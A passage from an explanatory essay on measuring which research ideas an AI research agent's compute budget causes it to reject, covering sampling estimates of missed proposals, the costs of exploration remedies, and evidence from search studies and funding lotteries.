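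People who search large document collections face the same problem. They estimate recall, their term for the retention rate, by checking random samples of the documents they retrieved and of those they didn't (Webber, 2012, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*). *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that a sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread ones to within 2 percentage points. That is the sample needed when the share is around 50%. For the example's share of 4.4%, testing about 280 of the 900 proposals would be enough, but that is still almost three times as many experiments as the agent ran.

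Predicting the results of rejected proposals would use less of an agent's budget than running them. Lenders make similar predictions because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found that inferring these outcomes could improve the models that score applicants only modestly. Correcting for the missing outcomes when evaluating the models was more promising. Their results suggest that using this correction to set acceptance rates could raise profits by about 8%.

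A fair test of rejected proposals must not use the agent's per-experiment cap, or hypotheses that need longer runs will fail again for the same reason. Whoever runs the tests also shouldn't know which proposals the agent rejected. Kanke took a similar precaution in rTaste by hiding the agents' rankings from the program that ran the experiments. Successes need to be repeated because some may be due to luck. If 3% of weak proposals beat the median by chance, 45 tests will produce one or two false successes.

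In this example, the extra tests increase the number of experiments by 45%. A reviewer could spread them over five similar searches, testing nine rejected proposals from each.

### Sampling expensive proposals more often

If only 100 of the 900 rejected proposals need a lot of compute, a random sample of 45 will contain about five of them. A reviewer who suspects that the budget excluded good compute-heavy ideas can test more of these proposals, but must then count each success as 1/π proposals, where π is the probability that the reviewer selected it.

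| | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 800 | 100 |
| Tested | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of selection (π) | 1/40 | 1/4 |
| Successes | 1 | 5 |
| Proposals each success represents | 40 | 4 |
| Estimated good proposals | 40 | 20 |
| 95% interval | 1 to 199 | 7 to 41 |

The estimated total is 60. Without the weights, the estimate from six successes in 45 tests would be 120, because the sample contains too many compute-heavy proposals, which succeeded more often. Sampling this way makes the estimate for low-compute proposals extremely uncertain. Every rejected proposal also needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that the reviewer never samples.

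### Comparing kinds of hypothesis across budgets

Researchers can also use the record to compare the hypotheses an agent tested with those it proposed, grouping both by type, by how much of the budget they need and by how long their effects take to appear. If 10% of the proposed hypotheses need long runs but only 1% of the tested ones do, the agent strongly favours short runs.

The random tests help show whether that is sensible. In the table above, 20% of the large-budget proposals tested were good, compared with 5% of the small-budget ones. If all successes are equally valuable, the large-budget tests produce more value per unit of budget as long as they use less than four times as much. The reviewer should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups, one will look neglected by chance.

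The next step is to repeat the search at two or three budgets, such as one, four and 16 times the original, with several runs at each. The original budget may have excluded the kinds of hypothesis that appear only at the higher budgets. But a rare kind is also more likely to appear in a longer run simply because the run includes more experiments. To correct for this, the reviewer can draw random sets of experiments from the longer runs, each with as many experiments as the original search, and count the kinds of hypothesis in each set.

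The number of distinct ideas can also be misleading. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a search whose archive of varied recommendations kept growing throughout, but the average difference in meaning between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which searches for programs, measures how many kinds of program it has found and how good the best of each kind is. The number of kinds rose quickly at first and then fluctuated. Both studies tracked variety as a search used up its budget, but separate runs at different budgets are still necessary because an agent may plan differently with a larger budget.

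### What the remedies cost

If the tests show that the agent overlooks some kinds of proposals, its user can reserve part of the budget for resource-intensive or low-ranked proposals, accept some rejected proposals at random, set separate quotas by resource use, or run fewer candidates for longer. Each option leaves room for fewer ordinary tests, which lowers the expected best score.

The table assumes a budget of 100 GPU-hours, ordinary tests that take one hour, and candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve. Scores are in standard deviations above the average accepted candidate and exclude anything found using the remedy itself.

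| Plan | Ordinary candidates tested | Expected best score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 100 | 2.51 | – |
| Reserve 10 hours | 90 | 2.47 | 0.04 |
| Accept each of 900 rejected one-hour proposals with 2% probability | 82 on average | 2.44 | 0.07 |
| Set aside 40 hours for ten-hour tests | 60 | 2.32 | 0.19 |
| Run every candidate for four hours | 25 | 1.97 | 0.54 |

Most of the losses are small because the last few of 100 candidates are unlikely to include the best one. The losses could be much larger if each experiment builds on the previous one, as in autoresearch.

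The benefit may be small too. When the trained filter from Xu and colleagues rejected half of all proposals, it kept 82% of those in the top 5%. Top proposals therefore made up 8.2% of the ones it kept and 1.8% of the ones it rejected, so a random test of a rejected proposal is less than a quarter as likely to find a top one as a random test of a kept proposal. Long tests also use up a reserve quickly, since ten hours covers only one ten-hour test. The 40-hour quota covers four, and it breaks even if ideas that need long tests are on average about one standard deviation better than ordinary ones.

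Randomly accepting some of the proposals a filter rejects also provides the random sample needed to estimate what the filter missed. If 2% are accepted, each success in the sample represents an estimated 50 among all the rejected proposals. Every proposal has at least a 2% chance of being tested in one search, and an 18% chance over ten, provided that accepted proposals skip all later filters and the budget can cover their tests. Without random acceptance, a class of ideas that the filter always rejects would never be tested.

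### Evidence from searches that used these remedies

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested random exploration in program search. They compared 30 search methods on 12 combinations of language model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The simplest method always modifies the best program so far. Another, called epsilon-greedy, instead picks a random earlier program 20% of the time.

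This method had the best overall result, but it helped on some combinations and hurt on others. Its advantage wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods compared (p = 0.68). The random picks were programs that had already run, so the study doesn't test random acceptance of rejected proposals.

The methods that did worst overall combined several ways of keeping the search varied, including MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. Keeping a search varied can therefore lower the best score it reaches.

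The same study compared running fewer candidates for longer with starting more and dropping most of them early. With a budget for five full searches, running five methods to the end scored 84.5% on average, while starting 12 and cutting them to five, two and finally one scored 85.8%. But on one combination, five full runs scored 51.1%, compared with 45.5% for starting 17 searches and keeping only one after a quarter of the run.

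In *Tackling Neural Architecture Search With Quality Diversity Optimization* (2022), Schneider, Pfisterer and colleagues tested something close to a quota system by changing Hyperband so that networks in different size or speed classes had equal chances of advancing. This simple version had an average validation rank of 5.9 among seven methods, behind random search at 4.9. A version that also used a model to choose candidates was 2.4 times as fast as a competing method at reaching that method's halfway result. In a separate test with seven speed limits, keeping the best network for each limit reduced the error at the loosest limit from 17.06% to 16.90% and made almost no difference at the strictest.

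These classes depend on how large or slow the finished network is, not on how much compute it takes to test. They also overlap, since a fast network meets every looser speed limit. A research agent would need classes that don't overlap, or tests that use little compute could fill the quota for tests that use a lot.

### Lotteries for research funding

Some research funders choose proposals partly at random. In the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, experts decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and a lottery helps choose among them. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that an evaluation found the lottery made funding less closely linked to applicants' earlier citations and more closely linked to signs of unusual research.

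Citations also varied more among projects in the lottery programme than among those in the fund's conventional programmes, and about a quarter of the lottery programme's grant holders said they had missed their original objectives. The lottery may not be the only cause of the greater variation, because the programme also asks for risky ideas and hides applicants' names.

A randomised study in New Zealand shows how hard such effects are to measure. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, followed 88 shortlisted researchers, some of whom had won funding by lottery, for an average of 3.8 years. In a HERC summary, Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, called the results inconclusive on whether funding affected later research output.

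Lotteries like these can't select a proposal that the experts have rejected. The British Academy also sets a quality threshold before its lottery, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. If a research agent's filter is biased against a class of ideas, a lottery among the proposals that pass won't correct the bias, so some of the random choices have to come from the rejected proposals.

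### Hypotheses the agent never proposed

These tests of rejected proposals cannot find a hypothesis the agent never wrote down. If the agent applies a compute limit while looking for ideas, as FARS from Tang and colleagues does, the user could instead let it propose ideas without the limit, record the estimated compute for each, and apply the limit afterward. Some of the missing ideas would then appear as rejected proposals, which the user could sample.

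This won't help with ideas the model wouldn't propose at any budget, and adding other models may not help much either. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on published papers. They measured variety as an effective number of distinct hypotheses, which counts similar ones as less than one each. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models to 3.6. For biology papers, the numbers were 2.6 and 3.1.
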